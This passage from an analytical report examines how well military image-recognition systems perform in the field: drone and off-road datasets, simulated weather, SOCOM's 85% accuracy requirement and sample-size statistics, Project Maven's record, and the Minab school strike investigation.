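
Scores have risen since, but slowly. The best entry in VisDrone's 2020 contest had a strict COCO-style mAP of 34.6. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DroneFINE*, reached 42.3, although the two scores are only loosely comparable because the contest used hidden test images. Their best score on UAVDT was 26.5. They also tested Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, on drone images without retraining it. It had some of the smallest drops in the satellite tests, but it scored 16.5 on VisDrone and 9.5 on UAVDT.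 Adapting it to each dataset raised these scores to 38.4 and 26.5, so broad pretraining did not remove the need for labelled drone images.

An overall score can also hide large differences between altitudes and camera angles. On HIT-UAV, the detector YOLOv4 found people with an average precision of 90%. Its lightweight version, designed for small computers like those a drone can carry, scored 17% and did worse as altitude increased. On SeaDronesSee, one detector scored 36.4 overall and another 21.8, at an IoU of 0.5. When Varga and colleagues averaged the scores over five bands of camera angle, the two detectors were almost equal, at 23.8 and 23.1. The detector with the higher overall score reached only 7.4 when the camera was close to horizontal.

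The effect of any one condition is hard to isolate in real footage. Detectors did better on UAVDT's night scenes than on its daytime ones, but the daytime scenes also contained more vehicles and clutter. Severe weather is mostly missing from such footage, and *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) describes its effect on remote-sensing images as largely unexplored.

### Simulated weather

A simulator can change the weather while keeping everything else the same. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, used one to build the Multiple Distribution Shift – Aerial dataset, with funding from the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulator, AirSim, placed a virtual drone at random positions above a simulated city and took pictures looking straight down. AirSim has separate controls for rain, snow, fog, dust and falling maple leaves.

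The team made six training sets of 1,000 images each. One had no weather effects. In each of the other five, one effect was strong and the rest were weak. They trained a separate copy of the DETR detector on each set to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction. They then tested each copy on 100 new images from its own condition and on three sets of 1,000 images in which several effects could be strong at once. They did not test copies on each other's conditions, such as the rain detector on snow, so the results don't measure how well training in one condition carries over to another. The table gives F1 scores.

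| Training condition | Own condition | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effects | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

All six detectors performed about equally well when tested in the conditions they were trained on, and all did worse in mixed weather. The one trained in clear conditions got worse by the most. On the second mixed-weather set, it found only 14% of the objects, and 84% of its detections were wrong. Training on bad weather seems to have helped, and the type of weather hardly mattered. One likely reason is that each of the five bad-weather training sets also included all the other weather effects at low strength, while the clear set had none.

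Ngu and colleagues also tried to catch errors with rules learned from the training data, such as that a pedestrian and a vehicle should not overlap. The system discards any detection that breaks a rule. For the clear-weather detector on the second mixed set, this raised precision from 0.16 to 0.54 and lowered recall only from 0.14 to 0.13. For the snow and dust detectors, precision rose by two or three points and recall fell by one to five. The rules made no difference for the other three detectors. Such rules can spare an analyst many false alarms, but they cannot recover missed objects, and the clear-weather detector still missed 87% of objects.

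Training and test images also came from the same simulated city, so a real drone over a new town would face a larger change than this. Rendered images don't pass through a real camera, which removes noise, corrects colours and sharpens edges. In *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) identify differences in this processing as a separate source of input shift. They warn that adding artificial noise to a finished picture may produce images that no camera would.

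Simulation can still be useful for choosing between detectors. *HazyDet* (2024) compared 19 of them on drone images with synthetic and real fog, and found consistent trends across the two. It also tested software that removes haze from a picture before detection. Most of these programs did not improve accuracy on real images, and some reduced it, even when the picture looked clearer. For *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (2022), Narayanan, Hu and colleagues filmed real scenes with and without haze and measured its density on the spot, which is more expensive than simulation.

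### A military requirement of 85%

In September 2025, SOFWERX, an innovation hub that works with US Special Operations Command, invited companies to offer vision models for unmanned systems operating at sea. The command's Unmanned Systems Autonomy and Interoperability programme (UxSAI) sponsored the call. UxSAI wrote in *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* that computer vision "rarely performs as intended", causing systems to miss or misclassify objects. The programme wanted precision, recall and F1 all above 85%.

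According to SOFWERX's *Computer Vision Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment Event*, 12 of 100 submissions went forward to briefings in October. The evaluators then tested models using the programme's own process and planned to make a final choice in January 2026.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it must exceed 85% whenever both of them do, and requiring it as well adds nothing. The requirement also sets no IoU threshold, number of test targets or flights, or sea state. It doesn't set how common targets should be in the test either, although precision depends on this. A detector with 85% precision and recall when one frame in ten shows a boat would have a precision of only about 5% on a patrol where one in a thousand does. UxSAI intended to measure false-alarm rates and missed detections separately, which would help to reveal this problem.

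### How many targets, and how many flights

Recall is simpler to test, because it depends only on the real targets. A test that proves recall above 85% with 95% confidence is one that a detector with a recall of 85% or less would pass at most 5% of the time. If such a detector meets n independent targets, the chance that it finds them all is at most 0.85ⁿ. This is 5.4% for 18 targets and 4.6% for 19, so the smallest sufficient test is 19 targets with no miss. If the rules allow one miss, the chance of passing is:

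0.85ⁿ + n × 0.15 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹

This first falls below 5% at 30 targets, where it is 4.8%. The tester has to set the number of targets and permitted misses in advance, because adding targets until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

Good detectors can easily fail these small tests. A detector with a true recall of 90% would find all 19 targets only 14% of the time. The test would need about 300 targets to give that detector an 80% chance of passing.

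A drone camera records 30 frames a second, so it can quickly collect 300 images of targets. But frames from one flight often show the same vehicle in the same light, against the same background and from a similar height. A detector that misses the vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in the next. In UAVDT, each vehicle appears in about 300 boxes on average. Wu and colleagues warn that the similarity between UAVDT's frames creates a high risk of overfitting. In their experiments, retraining all of a detector's image-processing layers improved its score on VisDrone but lowered it on UAVDT.

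Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. Suppose a test has N frames with one target in each, m frames per flight, and a correlation ρ between the results of any two frames from the same flight. Then:

effective sample = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If 10 flights provide 100 frames each, and frames from the same flight have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20. Longer flights would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of flights divided by ρ, which here is also 20, however many frames each flight provides.

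This difference in sample size can change whether a detector passes. If a detector finds the target in 88% of the 1,000 frames, treating the frames as independent gives a lower 95% confidence limit of about 86%, and the detector passes. With an effective sample size of 20, the limit is about 76%, and it fails.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a tester would have to estimate the real value from trial flights. The table shows how much the result depends on this value, with 100 frames per flight.

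| Correlation within a flight | Effective sample from 10 flights | Flights for an effective sample of 19 | Flights for an effective sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 | 3 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 152 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 18 | 271 |

Extra test flights help only if they differ from one another. Ten flights over the same harbour on one calm morning have the same weather and perhaps the same boats, so their results are correlated.

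Results on HIT-UAV show how a benchmark could appear to satisfy the requirement. YOLOv4 found 4,333 of the 4,780 objects and raised 678 false alarms, giving a recall of 91% and a precision of 86%. However, Suo and colleagues sampled a frame about every two seconds and divided the frames between training and testing, so the same parked cars could have appeared in both. SeaDronesSee has a similar weakness because its training and test frames came from the same videos. VisDrone and UAVDT use different locations for training and testing, which makes them a fairer test of how a model performs somewhere new.

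### When an opponent changes the images

All these calculations assume that the test flights are a fair sample of future missions. Unlike the weather, an opponent can react to a detector. Camouflage makes real targets look like their surroundings. Decoys make worthless objects look like targets, so the same image is less likely to show a real one. This is a form of concept shift. Jamming can cut the link to the operator, leaving the drone to rely on its small onboard computer, or disrupt navigation, so that the drone views the target from an unplanned position.

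Suppose a detector finds 95% of uncovered vehicles but only 40% of those under nets. If one test vehicle in ten is under a net, overall recall is 89.5%, which may well meet the requirement. An opponent who notices the weakness and covers eight vehicles in ten will reduce recall to 51% without any new technique. Recall in the worst condition that such an opponent can readily create therefore matters more than the average. More test flights with the original mix of vehicles would only make the 89.5% estimate more precise.

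The war in Ukraine offers some evidence of this, though little of it is numerical. Kakissis (2026) reports in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* that a Ukrainian company that once made pet cameras now supplies image recognition for attack drones. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He considered it effective in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. At his company, a human operator makes the final decision to strike.

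Matviyuk's figure is one manufacturer's estimate, given without a count of targets or a description of conditions. It still deserves some weight, because a seller has little reason to understate his product's performance. More flattering accounts tend to concern speed. *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, advertises the detection of Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds, but detection speed does not measure recall. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported, in *Without GPS and Constant Communication*, that AI helps drones to navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

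The war in Ukraine is also producing far more training data than any public dataset contains. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will train models on 500,000 hours of drone footage. UAVDT was drawn from about ten hours. The archive should contain real camouflage, smoke and damaged vehicles, which the public datasets lack. But it comes from one war, and the oldest footage may show vehicles and concealment methods that have since changed. Holding back a random part of the archive for testing would repeat the problem of flights shared between training and test data. A better test would use only flights made after the last training footage, preferably in another sector of the front.

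Battlefield footage from Ukraine is also of limited use to a programme that needs to recognise boats. In June 2026 the sponsors of the 85% requirement asked industry for artificial training video instead. Their call, UxSAI's *Synthetic Data Generation for Computer Vision (CV) Model Development*, states that collecting real images is expensive and cannot capture rare events or contested environments. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks ‘self-service’ synthetic data generation platform to boost drones’ computer vision* gives October 2026 as the planned date for choosing a supplier. UxSAI intends to judge the artificial video partly by training models on it and scoring them with standard measures. Those scores will be a poor measure of performance at sea unless the test images come from real flights.

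## Project Maven: accuracy in the field from Somalia to Iran

Project Maven, the US military's image-recognition programme, has run detectors on real missions since 2017, so it offers rare but patchy evidence of how such models perform outside benchmarks. Kraus (2026) points out in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the programme's budget is secret and that reporters have for years been unable to learn about it through freedom-of-information requests. Many of the public accuracy figures come from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that draws on hundreds of interviews.

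### The image models and the platform

People use the name Maven for two things, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, distinguishes. The programme's image models find and label objects in satellite and drone pictures. Maven Smart System is a software platform that displays their detections alongside other intelligence. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has been responsible for the imagery work since January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is the platform's main builder. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to take over all oversight of the platform.

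When an image model finds a possible target, the platform shows it inside a yellow box. The user checks the detection, compares the distance, time and fuel for each weapon that could reach the target, and can order a strike from the same screen. By 2024, the version at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, used 179 data sources. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the platform's large language models speed up other parts of targeting but do not find targets in images.

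A false target on the screen can therefore come from an image model, another sensor or an old database entry. A Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The platform's popularity is poor evidence that the image models are accurate, because users may value the combined map more than the detections.

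### Somalia, Afghanistan and the Philippines

Maven's models first went into the field in Somalia at the end of 2017, to analyse live drone video. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explains that the models examined each frame separately and found an object in some frames but not others, so the boxes marking objects flickered on and off. The operators found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. A Maven contractor later helped them make some use of it, but Kraus reports that more than half of the detections were still wrong, which means precision was below 50%.

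Some of the mistakes suggest input shift. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, mentions early models that labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. A model trained on few such scenes has little chance to learn what to ignore. Prevalence shift probably also contributed, because long surveillance videos contain few targets and precision falls when targets are rare. Separating the two causes would require knowing the models' recall and false alarms per hour.

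The models improved in Afghanistan, but models that succeeded 70% of the time there succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was dense jungle instead of dry, yellowish earth. This is mainly input shift, since the correct label for a person is the same in both countries. The relative drop is 57%, close to the 56% that was the largest Al-Emadi and colleagues measured when they moved satellite detectors between climate zones. The comparison is rough because the review does not define "success rate", which could mean recall, precision or a mixture of the two. Jungle also hides people completely at times, and retraining would not let a model find someone who is not visible in the picture.

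### Ukraine and the sea

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian forces and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. On its busiest day, the corps shared 267 possible targets. In the first weeks, however, the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, according to Bateman and Manson. Snow is another input shift. Searching for armour instead of people and pickup trucks also changes the mix of objects, which is a form of prevalence shift.

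The models also struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A tank without a turret looks unfamiliar, which is an input shift, but there may also be a concept shift. Someone labelling a general vehicle dataset would probably call it a tank, whereas an officer choosing targets needs to know that it is a wreck. Adding pictures of wrecks to the training data would help only after someone had decided how to label them.

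The Maven team gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, partly on the long column of armour heading for Kyiv. There is good reason to expect this to work, because recent labelled images improved accuracy in the worst region of the *WILDS* satellite task far more than special training methods did. But vehicles in one column share a road, a season and a formation, so a model tuned to them might still miss single tanks parked under trees.

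*Point, click, destroy* also reports that the programme reduced more than 1,500 models to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Choosing the best of many models tends to exaggerate their quality. Suppose all 1,500 had a true recall of 60%, and the team tested each on 100 targets. Chance alone would spread their scores, with a standard deviation of:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points

The 24 highest scorers would then average about 72%, although none was really better than the rest. Real models differ in quality and in the objects they look for, so the exaggeration was probably smaller. Testing the models on new images would show how much of the winners' advantage was real.

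According to the same review, Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. That is 50 times the rate in the earlier example of a satellite search for missile launchers, where fewer than one alarm in fifty was correct. If an analyst needed five seconds to dismiss each false detection, 1,000 square kilometres would take about 14 hours. The false-detection rate is hard to judge, though, without the recall at the same confidence threshold.

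The programme trained models to recognise Chinese warships and tried to install these models on drones, including small uncrewed boats. Manson told Hendrix that spray on a boat's lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship. A team that trained its models on clean pictures from ports and large vessels could easily overlook this input shift. Suitable data was also hard to get because the navy's P-8 patrol planes erased their hard drives after every mission. The team had to persuade the navy to keep recordings before it could train a model to find submarines.

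Officials told Manson that they would accept more errors at sea, where a missed shot hits water, than in a city. The same recall and precision can be good enough in one place and unacceptable in another. But the officials' argument assumes that civilian ships have left the area, which a model that cannot distinguish types of ship could not confirm.

### Analysts compared with the model

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises a 2024 Bloomberg report that contains the clearest comparison between Maven and people. Human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified objects 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell in other environments.

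The summary does not give the number of test objects. With 20 objects each, the 95% margin of error on a 24-point difference would be about 27 points, so chance could explain the gap. With 200 each, the margin would be about 8 points, and the analysts' lead would be clear. The summary also omits the types of object, any time limit for the analysts and the false-alarm rate for either side. The false-alarm rate is the most important omission because a model can find more objects simply by lowering its confidence threshold, so 60% may reflect a cautious setting as much as a lack of ability. It is also unclear whether the analysts and the model saw the same pictures.

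NGA lists objectives with which Maven has already helped military commands, including models that "meet or exceed human" performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. The 60% figure may therefore be well out of date, but neither organisation gives accuracy figures to show how much the models have improved or how close they are to human performance. NGA's pilot scheme for accrediting image models could provide a common basis for measuring progress.

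Even a model that is worse than a person can help, depending on how people use it. Treat the two percentages as recall. If analysts search every image and then check the model's detections too, they miss only the targets that both overlook. Assuming that the two miss targets independently, and that analysts recognise every real target once the model has marked it, their combined recall is:

1 − (1 − 0.84) × (1 − 0.60) = 93.6%

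In practice, people and models probably both miss small or hidden objects, so the gain would be smaller. If analysts look only at what the model marks, their recall cannot exceed 60%, which is lower than their recall without it. Improving what the analysts and the model find together is therefore a more useful goal than matching human performance on a test.

### Faster search and overlooked objects

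Maven's supporters argue mainly from the amount of imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's pictures from its satellites. An analyst's 84% applies only to images that the analyst has time to examine. If a team can examine a fraction c of the images and targets are spread evenly, it finds 0.84 × c of them, while the model finds 60% after processing everything. The model finds more whenever:

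c < 0.60 / 0.84 = 71%

At the Philippine success rate of 30%, the limit falls to 36%. Either condition is easy to meet when most images go unseen, so the argument from volume is strong even for a mediocre model. False alarms weaken the argument because somebody must check the detections, and at ten per square kilometre, checking could take up much of the time saved.

An assessment of the XVIII Airborne Corps's exercises, quoted by CSIS, found that about 20 people using Maven Smart System could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. This result is for the whole platform, and much of the saving may come from putting data on one screen. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven in its early years, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data. The assessment concerns efficiency, and a team can process targets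 quickly while misidentifying more of them.

Models have also sometimes detected people whom human observers missed or were slower to notice. During a raid in Somalia, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human observers had seen. On another occasion, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the model detected the shepherd in less than a second.

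Both cases show that the models can add something useful, but not how often they do. The team tested the models on the shepherd video because they already knew the man was there. A model that marked every rock and tree would also have found him at once, and the early models came close to marking everything. A fair test would include many similar videos with nobody in view and count false warnings as well as people found.

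A model that detects civilians near a target could be worth using even if it gives many false warnings, because delaying a strike for a second look usually does much less harm than killing a bystander. But it is dangerous to treat the absence of a warning as proof that the area is clear, because a model with a recall of 60% misses two people in five.

### Volume in the Iran campaign

The US used Maven on a much larger scale in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. By the White House's count, they had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days. These included more than 2,000 command posts and related targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The White House called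 all the targets legitimate, but news organisations reported damage to civilian buildings.

These totals do not measure the accuracy of image recognition. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's thousand strikes were not necessarily the result of AI, although Central Command says it used AI tools. Many targets came from lists that existed before the war. Image models matter most for targets that move or that nobody has recorded, such as mobile missile launchers, and the official totals do not separate these from fixed sites. A count of strikes also leaves out how many real targets a detector missed and how many false ones people rejected, both of which are needed to assess it.

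### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the campaign, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead. The building had once been part of a military base.

A preliminary US assessment found in March that the United States was at fault, according to an official cited by Michigan Public (2026), and the military then opened a formal investigation. Lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the findings in April and that Central Command then held on to it, Egypt Independent reports. The command's chief told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation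 Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still demanding the results on 13 July. Much of the evidence about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

That evidence points most clearly to an outdated record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes how the error went uncorrected. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement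 is years late.

Intelligence officers are expected to check old target records against newer NGA imagery or data, according to The New York Times (2026). That check could have caught the problem. The Decoder cites the same newspaper's finding that the imagery used was seven years old. In machine-learning terms, the database held an outdated label, and improving a detector's accuracy on benchmark images would not have corrected it.

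None of these accounts describes an image model mistaking the school for something else. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former military officials who say the compound was probably a planned target, from lists that people had compiled over decades. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. If reviewers had noticed an anomaly in the last day or two before the strike, they would normally have asked for a software comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did, so image recognition may have failed to prevent the strike because nobody used it on the school.

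Klare's account gives AI a larger possible role. He writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, although he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Both accounts could be partly right, since software might have ranked or passed on an old entry that a person had created. Investigators examined whether AI models were to blame, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. A failure of image recognition is therefore unlikely, but only the full findings could show how the entry got from the database to the final list.

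The human review also failed, though it is harder to say whether haste was the reason. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the command carried out vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence and described targeting as a neglected profession that had withered over two decades. Reviewers missed some chances to correct the record years before the war, when the pace of strikes put no pressure on them.

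### Whether better models would prevent mistaken strikes

Some of Maven's supporters expect it to reduce deaths from errors like this. In 2021, a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if the military had deployed AI on drone video sooner. Another argued that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a friendly-fire incident he witnessed in 2011, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Kraus also quotes a former Google engineer's objection that people who say AI will save lives rarely explain how.

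Her objection is fair, because the answer depends on the type of mistake. A detector can warn that somebody has walked into view, as in the shepherd video, but it can't tell from a picture of a car whether the driver is a fighter or an aid worker. In the only direct comparison available here, the machine was also worse than the person by 24 points, which conflicts with the claim that a machine cannot be worse.

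A tool that checked old records against new information would have been useful at Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because recent satellite pictures or an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, since even a list of Iranian businesses included the school. But image recognition alone might not have been enough. Christie and colleagues' network had only moderate success in recognising military facilities from satellite images, and a former barracks may look much like a school. A system that compared images over time would also flag many harmless changes, such as a new roof, so its value would depend on how many real changes of use it caught for each false alarm.

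*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes a map that outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. If those outlines come from existing records, a school missing from the records would have no outline, and the user would have one less reason to question the target.

### Human review at higher speed

A faster system can produce more mistaken strikes even if it makes no new kind of error. Let N be the number of strikes, e the share of proposed targets that are wrong, and d the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch. For small error rates, the expected number of mistaken strikes is about:

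N × e × (1 − d)

The table assumes that 1% of proposed targets are wrong. The larger number of strikes matches the Iran campaign, and the smaller number is a tenth of the larger.

| Wrong targets that reviewers catch | Mistaken strikes in 1,300 | Mistaken strikes in 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 26 |

The rates are illustrative, but they show that speed can lead to more mistakes both by increasing the number of strikes and by weakening review. Ten times as many strikes would mean ten times as many mistakes if reviewers caught the same share of wrong targets, and a fall in that share from 95% to 80% would quadruple the number again. To keep the number of mistakes constant while strikes increased tenfold, reviewers would have to cut the share of wrong targets they miss by 90%, for example from 10% to 1%.

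Some evidence suggests that people play a smaller part in these decisions than they used to. When Manson observed the XVIII Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, its decision process involved people at six points. With Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and a person only supervised at a fourth. A human commander still decided whether to strike. One officer told her that he approved the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

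That remark does not prove that he was careless, since the detections may have been correct and easy to check. It does raise concern about automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output without enough checking, which higher precision can make worse. A reviewer has to examine every detection if half of them are false, as in Somalia. But if 95% are correct, a reviewer who accepts everything without looking is right 95% of the time and gets little practice at spotting the false ones.

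*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a congressional hearing in September 2026 at which witnesses raised the same concern. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, because the person pressing it may lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this requirement does not specify how long a review should take or how many sources it should use.

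A thousand strikes in 24 hours of the Iran campaign is one every 86 seconds, but planners had prepared many of the targets long before and many people could review them in parallel, so the pace doesn't show whether reviewers had enough time. The share of errors that reviewers catch would be a better measure. The military could estimate it in exercises run at the speed of a real campaign, by adding known false detections and outdated records to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

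## Ground vehicles: from city driving data to military terrain

An analyst can check a detection in a satellite or drone image before anyone acts on it, but a driverless ground vehicle has to act on its own images within seconds, often with nobody watching. Armies want such vehicles for scouting and clearing minefields. The largest public collections of images taken from vehicles, however, come from civilian roads.

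### Five road datasets

| Dataset | Places | Weather and light | Sensors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany, and nearby roads | Clear days | Stereo cameras, lidar | Boxes, scored for cars, pedestrians and cyclists |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | Clear or overcast days | Stereo camera | Every pixel, 19 scored classes |
| BDD100K | United States, mainly around New York and San Francisco | Varied, with many night scenes | Dashboard camera | Boxes in 10 classes; every pixel in 10,000 images |
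| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | Includes rain and night | Six cameras, five radars, lidar | 3D boxes in 23 classes |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View | Includes rain and night | Five cameras, five lidars | Boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs |

Even driving datasets that cover varied conditions can have few pixel-labelled images of some of them. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) notes that about 40% of BDD100K's images with bounding boxes show night scenes, but only 345 of the 10,000 images with pixel labels do.

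Pixel labels matter more off-road, because a bounding box fits a car but not a muddy slope. Off-road researchers mostly use semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They score each class by its IoU, calculated as for boxes but by counting pixels. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over all classes, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

Only two of the 19 Cityscapes classes, vegetation and terrain, describe plants and natural ground. A network trained on these 19 classes cannot label mud, rubble or water as such, however clear the image. Deciding where to drive is also easier on streets. Kerbs and lane markings show where the road ends, signs follow a standard design, and a paved surface will almost certainly carry a car. A track may have no clear edge, and its surface may be the main danger. *OFFSEG* (2021) lists unclear class boundaries, uneven terrain and strong textures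 among the difficulties of applying city models directly to open country. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), a call for research on simulation, adds soil and plants that give way under a vehicle, and hundreds of kinds of obstacle.

Whether terrain is drivable can also depend on the vehicle. Mortimer, Hagmanns and colleagues (2023), in *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments*, point out that some vehicles can cross high grass or bushes and others cannot. They label high grass as drivable vegetation, while *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (2026) puts bushes in the same forbidden group as water. A network that learned which terrain is drivable from a small robot's data would face concept shift in a 12-ton tracked vehicle, even on the same hillside.

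### Fog, night, rain and snow

Sakaridis and colleagues built ACDC to measure how bad weather and darkness affect networks trained on street images taken in clear conditions. They drove around Switzerland and selected 4,006 images, divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. ACDC uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so the same network can be used on both without changing its labels. ACDC's training and test images come from different places.

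Each cell lists the mIoU of a network trained on Cityscapes, followed by the mIoU of the same design trained on ACDC.

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 / 65.7 | 29.0 / 55.5 | 52.6 / 68.7 | 43.3 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 65.3 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 / 54.5 | 30.1 / 45.3 | 44.5 / 59.3 | 40.2 / 57.1 | 38.0 / 55.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 / 69.1 | 25.0 / 60.9 | 50.0 / 74.1 | 42.0 / 69.6 | 41.6 / 70.0 |
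| HRNet | 38.4 / 74.7 | 20.6 / 65.3 | 44.8 / 77.7 | 35.1 / 76.3 | 35.3 / 75.0 |

HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes, so it lost more than half its score when tested on ACDC. Some of that loss may come from the different camera and country. HRNet reached 75.0 after training on ACDC, so the difficulty of the images was not the main cause of the loss.

HRNet was also the best of the four after training on ACDC but the worst after training on Cityscapes. Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that it had enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes, and they trained it on both datasets together to test this. It then scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so adding bad-weather images to its training did not reduce its performance in good weather.

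Labels from the new conditions were hard to replace. The best of eight tested methods for adapting a network with unlabelled images raised DeepLabv2's score from 38.0 to 45.7, while training on just 100 labelled ACDC images gave 47.1.

These scores are old, and newer networks start from much broader pretraining. Recent results on the GOOSE dataset, which Mortimer and colleagues recorded across all four seasons, show what that can achieve. *Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2025) describes an entry that came second in that year's contest with an mIoU of 84.5. The 2026 contest used finer classes, and *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) describes an entry that reached 75.4. The entry's developers found that the choice of pretraining mattered most and that the largest network they tried was the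 weakest. But GOOSE's training and test images share the same seasons and a similar mix of classes, so high scores on it do not show that pretraining has closed the performance gap between clear streets and a foggy night.

### From roads to open country

The main off-road datasets are small. RUGD has 7,546 labelled images, and GOOSE has 10,000, with 64 classes. RELLIS-3D has 6,235, collected on one university campus in Texas (Jiang, Osteen and colleagues, *RELLIS-3D Dataset*, 2020). When *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) pooled compatible datasets, the urban pool was 36 times the size of Cityscapes, but the off-road pool was only about twice the size of GOOSE. The paper also notes that off-road research has no equivalent of WildDash, a road dataset designed to test robustness.

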